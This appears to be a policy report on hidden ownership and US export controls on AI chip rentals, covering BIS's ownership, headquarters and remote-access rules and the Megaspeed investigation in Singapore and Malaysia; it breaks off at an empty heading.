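The 2018 FATF–Egmont Group study draws on 106 cases of concealed ownership from member countries. Shell companies were the most common vehicle. Front companies and bearer shares (which belong to whoever physically holds the certificate) appeared less often. Nominees featured in a large majority of the cases. The real owner typically kept some direct control and also used an intermediary or a stand-in, and few owners relied on a complicated structure alone. In most schemes, then, at least one other person could have known something about the real owner.

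That person was often a professional. Most cases involved a lawyer, an accountant or a company service provider, and investigators judged about half of these intermediaries complicit. The professions played different parts:

- Company service providers set up the most companies and accounts, but they mostly carried out other people's plans.
- Accountants appeared least often, but they were the likeliest to be complicit and to have designed the scheme.
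- Lawyers were in several cases unwitting or careless, and legal privilege sometimes kept ownership information from investigators.

Across all these cases, only four intermediaries reported their suspicions as FATF's standards require. In a parallel survey, 17 percent of participating countries placed no anti-money-laundering duties on the intermediaries' professions.

The study covers only schemes authorities discovered, so it can't show how common each method is among schemes that succeed. Front companies may be rarer than shells because they cost more to run, or they may be underrepresented because investigators miss them.

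FATF (2025) reported that only 16 percent of the countries it and its partner bodies had assessed were doing well against proliferation financing (the funding of weapons of mass destruction). In September 2025 FATF's president called shell companies the "getaway car" for criminals and promised to make them a key part of the next round of country assessments, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Financial crime watchdog calls for countries to come clean on shell companies* (2025). The first two reports of that round came out in December 2025, and FATF (2026) adopted three more in February, including one on Singapore.

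### Why a working business is a better disguise

An empty shell company is fairly easy to recognise once somebody inspects it. In a United Arab Emirates case in FATF's 2025 report, inspectors found that five companies suspected of moving money for a sanctioned network shared one address, tended to change their trade names before inspections, and had operations too small for the sums passing through them. Prosecutors froze 42 bank accounts holding about $18 million.

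Suppose an engineering firm with 200 employees and annual revenue of $150 million, which already runs large simulations, orders $20 million of chip time. The order is about 13 percent of its revenue and fits its line of work. Its accounts and tax returns are genuine. Most of its employees could honestly tell the operator that the firm is independent, because they would not know about any arrangement with someone else.

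A front company doesn't need a hidden owner. FATF reports that sanctions evaders set up local businesses in third countries or partner with existing ones, often in the industry that uses the goods they want. If an engineering firm is owned by its founders and rents chips on behalf of a foreign laboratory for a fee, its ownership records are accurate but don't identify the laboratory.

Front company arrangements can last for years. In January 2024 US prosecutors charged four Chinese nationals with using front companies in China to send American electronics to Iranian military bodies. The alleged scheme ran from 2007 until at least 2020, and the American suppliers thought the parts were staying in China.

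Asking where goods are going can stop a deal when ownership checks don't. In 2022 a Portuguese company tried to export drone motors through an intermediary in the United Arab Emirates, supposedly to a buyer in Kazakhstan. It dropped the deal when questions arose about the motors' destination. But in 2023 it exported other security and defence goods, probably to Russia, through Serbia and Hong Kong. A compute operator can similarly ask who will receive a model's weights, though this may only send the customer to a competitor.

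No single organisation is likely to have all the evidence against a well-run front. The engineering firm's bank might see $22 million arrive from abroad just before the firm pays $20 million for chips, while the operator sees only an ordinary customer's payment. For this sort of reason, FATF (2026) urged governments and businesses in July to share more information. It had already found that countries that combine several sources of ownership information prevent misuse of companies better than those that rely on one.

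### Lawful reasons to use a nominee or an offshore company

Most people who use these arrangements are not hiding anything illegal. Findley and colleagues write that a large majority of shell companies serve legitimate purposes, though they give no figure. A nominee called Cede & Co. is the registered holder of most shares in American listed companies, which lets brokers trade them without updating each company's register. Singapore requires every company to have a director who lives there, so foreign firms without local staff often hire one.

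Offshore companies have ordinary uses too. An investment fund with clients in 20 countries may choose the Cayman Islands because they add no tax to what the clients pay at home. Control by contract is also common. Foreign investors in many Chinese internet companies own shares in an offshore company that has contracts with the Chinese business but no shares in it, because China restricts foreign ownership in that industry.

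Secrecy can also have a commercial purpose. In the 1960s Walt Disney's company bought land for its Florida resort through companies with unfamiliar names, because the sellers would have raised their prices if they had known who was buying. Technology companies do the same when they buy sites for data centres. Similarly, an AI laboratory might rent chips through an intermediary to stop competitors from learning that it is about to train a large model.

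A customer like that wants to keep its name from competitors or the public, but can usually give it to a supplier in confidence. Refusing to tell the operator privately whom a nominee acts for is therefore much more suspicious than using a nominee. A dishonest customer can still give a false name, but the operator then has a specific claim to check and, if the contract provides for it, grounds to end the rental if the claim is false.

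## Export rules that look behind buyers and renters of AI chips

Since 19 November 2026, US export controls have required compute operators abroad to check whether anyone in China or certain other countries owns or controls their customers. BIS had already written two tests for companies that buy chips. One depends on how much of the buyer belongs to parties on a US list, and the other on where the buyer's corporate group has its headquarters.

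### The Affiliates Rule

Lawyers call BIS's suspended 50 percent rule of September 2025 the Affiliates Rule. According to the law firm Blank Rome, it counted owners on the Entity List, on the Military End-User List and under some of OFAC's sanctions programmes. BIS added their stakes together and, like OFAC, traced ownership down a chain of companies one tier at a time.

OFAC treats a company as either blocked or not, but BIS sets different terms for different listed parties, refusing almost every licence to supply some and considering others case by case. Under the Affiliates Rule, a company with several listed owners is subject to the most restrictive owner's terms. Suppose BIS refuses almost every licence for a listed party that owns 20 percent of a chip buyer, and sets milder terms for another that owns 35 percent. Together they own 55 percent, so the rule covers the buyer, and an exporter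 should expect a refusal.

Liability under the rule is strict, as the law firm's note *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (Cleary Gottlieb, 2025) points out. The rule also added to BIS's published "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before a sale. Red Flag 29 applies when an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign buyer but doesn't know how much. The exporter must establish the percentage, and if it can't, it needs a licence.

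This is much tougher than the rule for American banks, which may generally accept what a customer says about who owns it. Under Red Flag 29, a buyer that is vague about who owns its shares may lose the sale. But the red flag applies only if the exporter knows that the buyer has a listed owner. If a nominee holds the listed party's shares, the exporter may see no red flag, although strict liability would still apply.

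The suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which began in November 2025, was due to end on 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. BIS received public comments on the rule but has left them for later rulemaking. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will take effect again in its original form.

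During the suspension, the restrictions generally apply only to companies that BIS has named. Blank Rome notes that exporters should still look for red flags when dealing with an unlisted subsidiary of a listed party.

### Where the parent company has its headquarters

The second test is based on where companies are headquartered rather than on a list of names. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country in what BIS calls Country Group D:5. The group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran, and BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. The rule applies wherever the buyer is located, so it covers a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary.

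BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the headquarters test predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied everywhere outside the United States. Exporters had reason to wonder whether the test was still in force. BIS had made it part of that rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, under the Biden administration in January 2025. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters to investigate their customers' corporate structure and headquarters thoroughly.

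The table applies both tests to some invented chip buyers.

| Chip buyer | Affiliates Rule, when in force | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|
| New Singapore subsidiary of a listed Shanghai laboratory | Covered | Covered |
| New Singapore subsidiary of an unlisted Shanghai laboratory | Not covered | Covered |
| Dutch subsidiary of a listed Turkish company | Covered | Not covered |
| Independent Singapore company in which four listed Chinese firms hold 20 percent each | Covered | Probably not covered |
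| Singapore company owned by an unlisted individual in Shanghai | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The headquarters test covers the unlisted laboratory's subsidiary in the second row from the day it is created, without BIS having to discover the laboratory, decide that it is dangerous and publish its name. The test is also often easier to apply than an ownership calculation, because an honest subsidiary can usually name its ultimate parent and most large companies are open about where their headquarters are.

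But the May 2026 guidance doesn't define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent", and either can be unclear. For example, a start-up founded in Beijing might set up a new parent company in Singapore and move its chief executive there, while 300 of its 340 staff stay in Beijing. Its headquarters could be where the parent is registered, where the senior managers are based or where most of the work is done.

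Registration can't be enough on its own, because many of China's largest internet groups have a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands, and a test that treated them as Caymanian would be useless. The location of senior management is a more natural reading. In *Hertz v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court used something similar to decide which state a corporation belongs to, choosing the place from which its top officers direct it. BIS isn't bound to follow that case, and managers can move more easily than a whole company, so an exporter that relied on a chief executive's recent move to Singapore would be taking a risk.

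Dispersed ownership causes a different problem. Chinese firms together own 80 percent of the company in the table's fourth row, but none is its parent in the ordinary sense, so the company is its own ultimate parent, and its headquarters are in Singapore. An equal joint venture between a Chinese company and a Malaysian one is even harder to classify, since it arguably has two parents or none. The test can also cover a Shanghai laboratory owned mostly by American funds, because it depends on where the company is run from, not on who its investors are.

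### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

Both tests cover chips that someone ships or hands over. They left out rentals because BIS did not regard renting out a chip as exporting it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Similarly, BIS did not treat letting foreigners use a program on an American server as an export if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

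The reasoning made sense when it was new, because export controls cover items, and someone who rents a chip receives the results of a calculation, not the chip. With AI, though, the result can be a finished model.

By 2026 many people in Washington saw this as a gap in BIS's powers. On 12 January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. The think tank IAPS supports the idea in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

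BIS had also begun to collect information about renters. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026), published in January, required applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users by their location or their ultimate parent's headquarters.

### The November 2026 rule, condition by condition

BIS did not wait for Congress. Its new rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations, still attaches to the chips and not to the rental contract. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and the account by Morrison Foerster, a licence is necessary when all of these conditions hold:

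1. The items are advanced AI chips, or equipment containing them, that US export law covers.
2. Somebody exports them, ships them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
3. That party has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for a company that fails the headquarters test.
4. The computing power is not for a commercial recommender system, the kind of software that chooses products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

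The second condition also covers chips that have already been delivered, because a change in how someone uses a chip counts as a transfer. Suppose an operator in Malaysia legally bought 5,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Shanghai laboratory, a number below the threshold. If the laboratory asks for 300 more, the total of 800 would exceed the threshold, and the operator would need a licence even though no chip moves. Morrison Foerster adds that this holds even for someone who had no part in the original sale.

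The rule also lacks the exemption, common in US export law, for foreign products with a small amount of American content. A covered chip stays covered when a manufacturer abroad builds it into a server.

Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded facts they knew or deliberately avoided finding out, so an operator can't protect itself by refusing to ask who a customer is. The standard is still more lenient than strict liability, because an operator that asked sensible questions and received convincing lies would have a reasonable defence.

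Suppose that Tern Data is run from Singapore and the laboratory directing its training run is in Shanghai. Tern passes the headquarters test because it has no Chinese parent and its investor lives outside China. But BIS's description of the rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so the operator would need a licence if it knew the chips were being used for the laboratory. This improves on the Affiliates Rule and the older headquarters test, both of which could miss Tern because they depend mainly on the corporate family of the company that buys the chips.

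The weak point is then what the operator knows. It would struggle to deny knowing about the laboratory if the laboratory's engineers had joined its sales calls, but it might not know if Tern's own manager handled everything and described the model as Tern's.

According to its summary of the rule, BIS requires operators to conduct "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This is wider than the licence condition because it covers individuals as well as companies and includes control without ownership. An operator that discovers that a Shanghai businesswoman owns all of its Singapore customer may not need a licence, because she is not a company with a headquarters, but it would have good reason to ask whom the customer is working for. The summary sets no minimum percentage, such as 25 or 50, below which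 an operator can safely stop looking.

Data centres that already supplied this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which seems to mean they could lose access to new chips. BIS reviews applications case by case.

The exemption for recommender systems depends on what the chips are doing, not on who owns the customer. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models. An operator that rents chips to such a company would need to know which kind of work the chips are doing, and the customer could switch between them in an afternoon.

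### How much computing the threshold allows

Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Newer chips reach it sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them are enough.

Dividing the threshold by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second. If the chips average 40 percent of their top speed, as in the calculation for Tern, then over 90 days they perform

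7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double that total without changing the cluster's TPP, because TPP weights operations by bit length, so twice as many operations on numbers half as long count the same.

A cluster at the threshold could still train a useful model. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model released in December 2024 that became the basis for DeepSeek's R1, took around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard estimate. The same cluster would need about four months to do that much computation, more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and far longer to match the largest runs of 2026.

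Because TPP measures speed, the threshold slows a laboratory down but puts no limit on its total use. A Chinese laboratory could rent 700 H100s for two years without crossing the threshold and perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Tern's entire run. Few laboratories would want to, because a model that took two years to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

Splitting the work across several sites is a more practical way to avoid the limit. BIS anticipated this and counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator with three connected sites and 300 H100s at each for the same Chinese laboratory would be over the limit. If the laboratory instead rented 300 chips from each of three unrelated operators, each operator might believe it was well below the limit, though the laboratory's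 training would be slower.

It's less clear how to count several small Chinese customers at one site. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes it as going to "companies". Twenty unrelated start-ups with 40 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if BIS counts their use together. A cautious operator would add them up. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how to aggregate use as key subjects for industry comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

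### Are data centres inside the United States covered?

Probably not, although BIS's wording is untidy. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its more detailed description covers data centres "wherever located".

The conditions for a licence point towards the narrower reading. A chip that goes to a data centre in Virginia has not been exported. Under the general definitions in the export regulations, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. If an American operator starts renting its Virginia chips to a Shanghai laboratory, there has been no export, re-export or in-country transfer. "Wherever located" therefore most likely means anywhere abroad, including countries for which no licence is otherwise needed.

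On that reading, the same laboratory could rent 4,000 chips in Virginia without triggering this rule, but not in Malaysia. That would be odd for a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American technology. One defence is that American authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia, seize its records and question its staff. The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap more directly by giving BIS power over remote access itself. BIS may have based the new rule on exports and transfers because it thought it had little of that power already. In Wiley's view, the rule materially narrows the earlier position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

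The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reporting as monthly. An American cloud company could therefore ship chips to its own Singapore site without a licence for the destination, but it would still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

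### Objections to the rule

Governments and companies in Southeast Asia have the most immediate complaint. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes a two-tier market in which local operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google get exemptions. Every data centre in Singapore would also have to audit its clients' direct and indirect ownership. Small operators have fewer lawyers than Microsoft to handle these audits, and are already at a disadvantage in getting chips.

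Singapore's government said it was studying the measure and looking for ways to give Singapore companies trusted access to chips. It also said it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). BIS has reserved the right to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing, which gives Singapore a reason to appear cooperative.

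The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments for Chinese customers "contestable". Operators had fairly good grounds for thinking that those deployments were lawful. They could point to BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, and the May 2026 guidance expressly did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using their chips. It would be harsh to punish operators for relying on these documents, at least where they were open about whom they served.

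Other critics worry about American interests. The American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, accepted that legislation on remote access would probably slow foreign adversaries' military and AI development, but thought it would probably limit US innovation too. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis a few days before the rule, supported some restrictions but warned that poorly designed ones damage US interests. Both sources discuss such restrictions in general, and neither could have taken this rule's threshold or exemptions into account.

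BIS defends the rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls. It is hard to see why a Chinese company that needs a licence to buy 1,000 chips in Malaysia should be free to rent them there without one. The exemption for recommender systems, the threshold and the case-by-case review also partly answer the economic objection, since they leave room for ordinary business. How much room depends on how many licences BIS grants, which isn't yet known.

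Companies may pull back from China further than the rule requires. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that suppliers and investors were "putting the brakes on anything related to China" by early December. Some Chinese customers who need no licence would then find it hard to rent chips, much as cautious banks turn away customers whom no sanctions rule covers. Customers with harmless plans would also have a reason to hide a Chinese connection, which would make dishonest customers harder to identify.

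### Anthropic's ownership policy

Private companies can apply an ownership test without a government requiring it. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, barred companies from using its services if their ownership put them under the control of places where it does not offer those services, such as China. The ban includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places, no matter where the customer itself operates. Anthropic explained that some companies had been getting access through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries.

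Anthropic's policy combines two tests that BIS had kept separate. Like the Affiliates Rule, it sets an ownership threshold, but it counts owners by where they are headquartered rather than whether they are on a list. The Singapore company with four Chinese shareholders would be covered if Anthropic adds their stakes together, even though it has no Chinese parent. A 50-50 joint venture would meet the Affiliates Rule's threshold but fall just short of the majority that Anthropic's policy requires, though Anthropic could still refuse it on grounds of control.

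Anthropic was deciding who may use a finished model, but a compute operator could put the same condition into a rental contract. The operator could turn a customer away without proving anything to a court, and it could require a full ownership chart before accepting a large order. Tern would still pass, because its owner is a property investor with no company in China. To cover the laboratory, the operator would need a further condition that applies to anyone for whom the customer is training the model.

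## The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, would probably have passed every ownership test in US export law until 23 November 2026, when BIS put it on the Entity List. By then American officials had spent about two years investigating whether it was sending restricted chips to China.

Who owned Megaspeed, who rented its chips and whether any chips went to China are separate questions, and a suspicious answer to one does not settle the others. A company could keep every chip in Malaysia or ship them all to Shanghai, whether its owners were Chinese or Singaporean.

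### Who owned Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to the filings described in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Tom's Hardware notes that it was an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese games company that had ties to the state. Liang's *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (2026) traces the later changes through the records of Singapore's company regulator. In March 2023 the company took the name Megaspeed, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's managing director from that month until November. Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, then took over all 10 million shares.

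Swiftdata and Megaspeed have the same sole director, a Singaporean whom Liang calls Tan Yong Pong and AsiaOne calls Tan Yong Peng. In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registered address to a unit in Midview City, a business complex. When Liang visited in November, an interior design firm had been using the unit for more than four years. The firm's co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. The firm and Swiftdata share a company secretary, which may explain the address. Small companies often share secretaries and addresses, but it is odd for the parent of a business with billions of dollars in assets to do so.

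Reporters had looked for Tan a year earlier. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, went to the address of another company he owns and found a co-working space with no record of the company. None of this shows that Tan holds anything on another person's behalf. Singapore's register of controllers might help settle whether he does, but outsiders can't search it.

There is better evidence that the filings left out someone who ran the company. According to the filings, Huang gave up her post in November 2023. But American and Singaporean officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), and Megaspeed says she left in 2025. Singapore's police investigated her as one of the company's "key controllers". In February 2026 they found insufficient evidence of an offence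 but concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). They gave her a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore.

The claim that Chinese state money was invested in Megaspeed's corporate network concerns an earlier period. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026), a TIME investigation, used corporate records to connect Megaspeed through a web of companies to "historical Chinese state investment". *Alice Huang's Rise* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article, places 7Road, Megaspeed's former parent, in a network around Hexi Investment, the Shanghai private equity firm where Huang began her career. The same investors and limited partnerships recur across its deals. A state fund that once invested in a company's former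 parent doesn't necessarily own any of the company today, so these findings are compatible with Nvidia's position that Megaspeed is a non-Chinese company based in Singapore.

### A $3 billion company with little capital

Megaspeed had total assets of $75 in 2022, according to Singapore records cited in *Megaspeed's megafast money* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Liang puts total assets at $32.9 million for 2023 and almost $3 billion for 2024. Revenue rose from almost nothing to $294.3 million in 2024, and liabilities rose from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion.

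Megaspeed's assets exceeded its liabilities by about $10 million at the end of 2023. AsiaOne reports that the company then lost $20 million after tax in 2024. Unless its shareholders put in more capital, it would have ended that year owing more than it owned. It spent only $844,555 of cash on investing activities in 2024, far less than the growth in its assets, so suppliers, lenders or customers must have financed nearly all of the hardware.

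A young company can grow this way lawfully, for example by leasing equipment against long rental contracts. But whoever financed Megaspeed had far more money at risk than its shareholder did, and an ownership search does not cover creditors.

Megaspeed's auditors gave its accounts unqualified opinions, the best result available. Auditors normally check that a company's main assets exist, so this counts somewhat in its favour. Megaspeed has not published accounts for 2025.

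### Who rented the chips

Megaspeed received $294.3 million in payments in 2024. Thairath Online names the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of Megaspeed's key clients. If the chips stayed outside China, this business was probably legal at the time, regardless of who owned Megaspeed.

BIS's November 2026 listing also covers Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that ChinaTechNews describes as an Alibaba subsidiary. This is further evidence of a connection between the two groups, but BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason for the listing and did not accuse anyone of unlawful renting.

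An investigator would have had to look for Alibaba in Megaspeed's rental contracts and access logs, not among its owners.

### Whether chips went to China

Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 units, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online. More than half were Blackwell chips, which the United States had barred from export to China. The import data does not show whether the hardware stayed in the country it entered.

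The allegation that some of it did not stay rests on indirect evidence. Crypto News Navigator, summarising reports from December 2025, says imports far exceeded the computing that investigators could see in use. In a 2024 investor presentation, Megaspeed boasted of a very large cluster in an unnamed "specific area". Investigators then found a company in China that used the same branding and advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia chips near a site in Shanghai.

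Revenue offers a rough way to check whether the chips were in use in Southeast Asia. If Megaspeed rented out 136,000 chips all year at an assumed $2 an hour each, it would take in

136,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $2.4 billion a year.

Its 2024 revenue was about an eighth of that. But much of the hardware arrived later, so this gap doesn't show that chips were missing. The unpublished 2025 accounts would be a fairer test.

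According to a more recent report, Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms raised $301 million against AI equipment in China* (2026), businesses linked to Huang raised that sum in China against up to 764 AI servers and computing modules already there. Investigators would need serial numbers to learn whether any of these machines ever belonged to Megaspeed. The servers could also contain chips that were legal to sell in China.

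Megaspeed denies moving chips illegally. It said in a statement dated 23 December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no violations, and it was still using that statement almost a year later. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) also quotes Nvidia as saying the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Malaysia's trade ministry also saw no clear evidence of violations at the time.

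These inspections provide some evidence, but it is hard to know how much without the inspectors' own reports. Counting the chips at a site reveals a shortage only if the inspector also knows how many should be there. Megaspeed has now hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count, matched against purchase records by serial number, could largely settle whether any chips are missing.

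### Two governments investigate

Singapore's police and customs have been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025. They suspect false declarations in the purchase of servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police have looked into whether the servers then went elsewhere. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its inquiry is about fraud. Lying to a supplier about where servers will end up can be a crime in Singapore even if sending them to China is not.

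The US Commerce Department opened its own investigation in 2024. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* brought the case to wide attention on 9 October 2025. In a letter of 13 October, Senator Cotton's office asked the department to examine Megaspeed's "suspicious ownership, affiliations".

The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the two departments promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". They also disclosed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. Nvidia's claim that the allegations were debunked is less reassuring given that it had stopped selling to the company, though it could have stopped out of caution without believing them.

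The Entity List rule covers seven companies, including Megaspeed, Swiftdata and the Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips and does not say that diversion took place. BIS can list a company on much weaker evidence than a criminal court would require.

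Malaysia responded the next day. Its investment agency is to advise every data centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). Malaysia is also investigating Speedmatrix for possible diversion, despite the earlier lack of clear evidence.

### What the ownership tests would have shown

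The table applies four tests to Megaspeed as it stood between Swiftdata's takeover in November 2023 and the US listing three years later.

| Test | Result | What would have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions-list screen | No match | An earlier listing |
| 50 percent test | Not restricted | Proof that listed parties owned half of Swiftdata |
| 25 percent test | Swiftdata's declared owners, and one manager | Proof that a declared owner was a nominee |
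| Ultimate-parent test | Swiftdata, in Singapore | Proof of a Chinese parent, or that the group was run from China |

The Commerce Department's list still did not include Megaspeed on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), so screening against the list would have cleared the company. A screen that matches both name and country could still fail, because BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, although "PT" denotes an Indonesian company. Malaysia's trade ministry counts only two of the seven companies as Malaysian, according to The Star's *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026).

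The 50 percent test applies only when an owner is listed, and none of Megaspeed's known owners was on the list before November 2026. BIS's version of the test was also in force for only about six weeks in autumn 2025. If it returns after 10 January 2027, the listing of Swiftdata will extend to any new company that Swiftdata owns at least 50 percent of.

A 25 percent test would presumably have identified Huang between March and November 2023, while a company with her name owned Megaspeed. After that, the ownership part of the test would have identified whoever owned Swiftdata on paper. The one manager named could have been Tan, the sole director, so Huang might not have appeared.

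The ultimate-parent test comes closest to explaining why the dates matter, because before March 2023 it would have led to China. BIS began applying its headquarters test to advanced chips on 17 November 2023, the month Swiftdata took over. OFAC treats a transfer close to the date of sanctions as a red flag. But 7Road had already given up the company eight months earlier, so the timing gave an exporter at most a reason to ask about the transfer.

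If investigators showed that the similarly branded company in China had been directing Megaspeed, Megaspeed might have failed the test all along, even though no ownership record had changed.

### Warning signs outside the share register

The most obvious warning was how fast Megaspeed grew. It had almost no revenue in 2023 but took delivery of billions of dollars' worth of chips soon afterwards, which a supplier could have questioned without knowing who owned the company. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, told The New York Times that Megaspeed raised "many red flags", including its claims about its ownership and possible ties to sanctioned entities.

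A visit to its offices would also have raised questions. Neighbours of the Singapore headquarters told the news agency AFP that they had seen nobody come or go for months, and the Thai subsidiary's address was a two-desk room in a co-working space, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). This is weak evidence about 2024, because cloud companies can run on few staff and the press visits came after the company was already in trouble, but an exporter could have visited the offices that year.

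About $4.0 billion of Speedmatrix's $4.6 billion in imports came from Aivres, an American server maker, according to Bollwerk's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*. Aivres changed its name from Inspur Systems after the United States put its Chinese parent, Inspur Group, on the Entity List. The Chinese state still owns one-third of Aivres, below the 50 percent line, according to Culper Research, an investment firm quoted by Hedge Fund Alpha. Culper had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price. Even if Culper's figures are right, a test of Megaspeed's owners would not have found Aivres's links to China, because Aivres sold to Megaspeed and did not own it.

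Culper also points to a report that the landlord Bridge Data Centres had dropped Megaspeed as a tenant. Landlords know how many servers a tenant has installed and how much electricity the servers draw, and an investigator would want to compare those figures with customs records.

### An operator that knew its Chinese customer

According to Culper, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Aivres would supply $2.5 billion worth of Blackwell chips to a Malaysian operator, which would lease the servers to ByteDance. Aivres had also supplied Megaspeed with chips of the same generation, but in this case the operator knew who would use the chips before they arrived.

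It is more useful to apply the ultimate-parent test to the customer than to check the operator's own shareholders, which would add almost nothing. The test is quick for ByteDance because its headquarters are in Beijing. Officials could then debate openly whether to allow the deal. Even at $100,000 per chip, the order would be for 25,000 chips, about 75 times the number of B200s that BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access allows without a licence. The operator would therefore need a licence unless the servers ran only recommender systems.

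Alibaba's reported rentals from Megaspeed may have been legally much the same. Megaspeed's landlords and Nvidia could have asked Megaspeed for its customer list in 2024, and a truthful answer that included Alibaba would probably have revealed nothing illegal at that time.

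## What a compute operator can learn about a customer

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report the ones that train large AI models. The department has not finalized the proposal, but it contains the most detailed official list of what a compute operator might have to collect. Operators also keep billing, network and support records for their own purposes, and some of these can help identify the developer.

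### The US proposal of January 2024

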